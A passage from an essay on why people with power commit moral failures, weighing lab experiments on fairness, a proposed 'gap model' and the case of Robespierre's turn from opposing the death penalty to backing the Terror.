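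Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez studied a case that comes closer to being open. One person proposed how to split $10, and the other could accept or turn the offer down, leaving both with nothing. The proposer could offer $5 each, keep $8 and offer $2, or let a coin toss choose between those splits. Most people in both roles thought the equal split was fair and the $8/$2 split unfair. They disagreed about the coin toss, which would give the proposer $6.50 on average if the other person accepted. Eighty-one per cent of proposers thought it was fair, compared with 51 per cent of receivers. Proposers also guessed that 76 per cent of receivers would agree with them. The receivers had a stake as well, so their even division doesn't prove that fairness leaves the question open. But the two groups did disagree in the direction of their interests when they had no clear rule, though they mostly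 agreed about the two fixed splits, where the rule was clear.

### Small power and great power

None of these experiments gave anyone a new kind of power. The leaders in the study by Giurge and colleagues made one decision and could earn at most €18.50. Everyone in the room had understood dividing money since childhood, and an experimenter could have stopped the leaders at any time. Their behavior is evidence that ordinary people given a little power over strangers will sometimes take more than their share. It does not let us estimate how many would do so if they ruled a province, where the gains are greater, more people may be watching, and the ruler has been through some process of selection.

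Selection could make moral failure under power more or less likely, depending on who wants power and why. *Allure of Power* (2025) describes an experiment that lets people pay for power over someone else's outcome and compares what they spend with how they use the power. Some buy power and never use it. Lacking power also carries risks, as *Powerlessness Also Corrupts* reports that people with less power lie more to promote themselves.

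Laboratory experiments provide better evidence about how power causes moral failure than about how much it causes. Random assignment shows that discretion can cause selfish decisions, which is evidence against the theory that only bad people misuse power. The experiments are a weaker test of the gap model, because the money games contain few real gaps. Researchers could test it better by combining Bendahan's method with Konow's. They would first ask people with no stake to judge a set of decisions, then separate the cases on which nearly everyone agreed from those on which people remained divided when asked again some months later. Then they would give leaders high or low power over both kinds of case. If power increased selfishness mainly in the divided cases, this would support the gap model. If it increased selfishness equally in the clear cases, this would support the breach and change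 models, and asking the leaders to judge the same cases for strangers would help to distinguish between those two.

### Robespierre and the death penalty

The French revolutionary Maximilien Robespierre stated his standards publicly before he had much power. In May 1791 he asked the National Assembly to abolish the death penalty. He argued that it was unjust, that it did not prevent crime, and that judges make mistakes and an execution cannot be undone. He accepted killing an attacker in self-defence, but said that a society that executes a disarmed prisoner is as barbaric as a victor who kills his captives. That same month he persuaded the Assembly to bar its own members from sitting in the next one.

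The Assembly kept the death penalty. In December 1792 a new assembly, the Convention, was debating what to do with the deposed king, Louis XVI. Robespierre reminded the deputies that he had wanted to abolish capital punishment, and said that he still hated it. But he argued that Louis was an exception, because a dethroned king endangered the republic merely by being alive, whether in prison or in exile. He concluded that Louis had to die for the country to survive. The Convention had Louis executed the following month.

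In July 1793 Robespierre joined the Committee of Public Safety, a group of deputies that came to run France during war and rebellion. In June 1794 his colleague Georges Couthon presented a law on trials before the Revolutionary Tribunal in Paris, and Robespierre pressed the Convention to pass it. The law took away the right to a defence lawyer, let juries convict without hearing witnesses, and made death the only penalty. The tribunal sent about 1,400 people to the guillotine in less than seven weeks. Robespierre's opponents then overthrew and executed him.

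The law of June 1794 plainly contradicted what Robespierre had said in his 1791 speech about fallible judges and disarmed prisoners. If judges make mistakes even under good procedures, a court that hears no defence will make more. The king is a harder case. Louis was a captive, and Robespierre had compared killing captives to barbarism. But an ordinary captive is harmless once imprisoned, and Robespierre thought that a king was not. His standards may have left open whether Louis could be killed, or he may have made a clear case look open because he wanted Louis dead.

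The breach model does not fit Robespierre well, since he raised his old opposition to the death penalty himself and argued against applying it in front of the whole Convention. Under the revelation model, his 1791 speech against the death penalty would have to be insincere. That is possible, because it is easy to say things one doesn't believe, but he was defending an unpopular cause that lost. The change model has more in its favour, because in three years he lived through invasion, civil war and the murder of colleagues. But he also gained power in those years, so his life cannot show whether power or these events changed him. He held no executive office when he spoke against the king, so his own power cannot explain that first exception.

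On the gap model, the exception for Louis mattered because it committed Robespierre to the principle that the state may kill a prisoner whose survival endangers the republic, which applied to many people besides kings. He adopted this principle in a doubtful case, but could then use it in cases that his earlier standards had settled. Limited terms did not prevent this, because the Committee's mandate lasted only a month but the Convention kept renewing it.

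### Whether the gap model offers an excuse

The obvious objection to the gap model is that it explains something rare and gives everyone else who abuses power an excuse. Most crimes of the powerful violate ordinary moral standards. Rulers steal, torture prisoners and have their rivals murdered, and they learned as children that such things are wrong.

The complaint is right about most of what tyrants do. By her own standards, the steward does wrong when she fills her barns, however new the device she uses. It would also be a mistake to take a ruler's word that her values did not settle the case, because the dictators in Konow's experiments readily found doubt in cases that people with no stake thought were clear. That is another reason to leave the judgement to her deputies.

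The model can explain how someone with decent standards comes to commit the ordinary violations. Suppose that nothing settled whether the steward could use the device for the dam, and she used it because of the mill. By the next morning she has a stake in the question that she did not have before. If a manufactured yes is not consent, she has overridden a village, so every later doubt about the device is also a doubt about what she did. She can avoid that doubt by continuing to hold that a manufactured yes is consent, and by applying this view to new cases. Using the device on a second village is then easier than using it on the first, and she can also use it to make people agree to what she wants done with a harvest.

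Nobody has tested this sequence directly, and testing it would require following the same people from an open case to a clear one. If this sequence does happen, it is evidence against the idea that the model is lenient, because the gap covers only a single night, and her secrecy the next day was already a violation on every reading of consent. Under this model, the deputies also had a reason to act early. Before the dam, they would only have had to persuade her to wait and ask, but afterward they would have had to persuade her that she had wronged a village. By the time she was filling her barns, she could have used the device on them.
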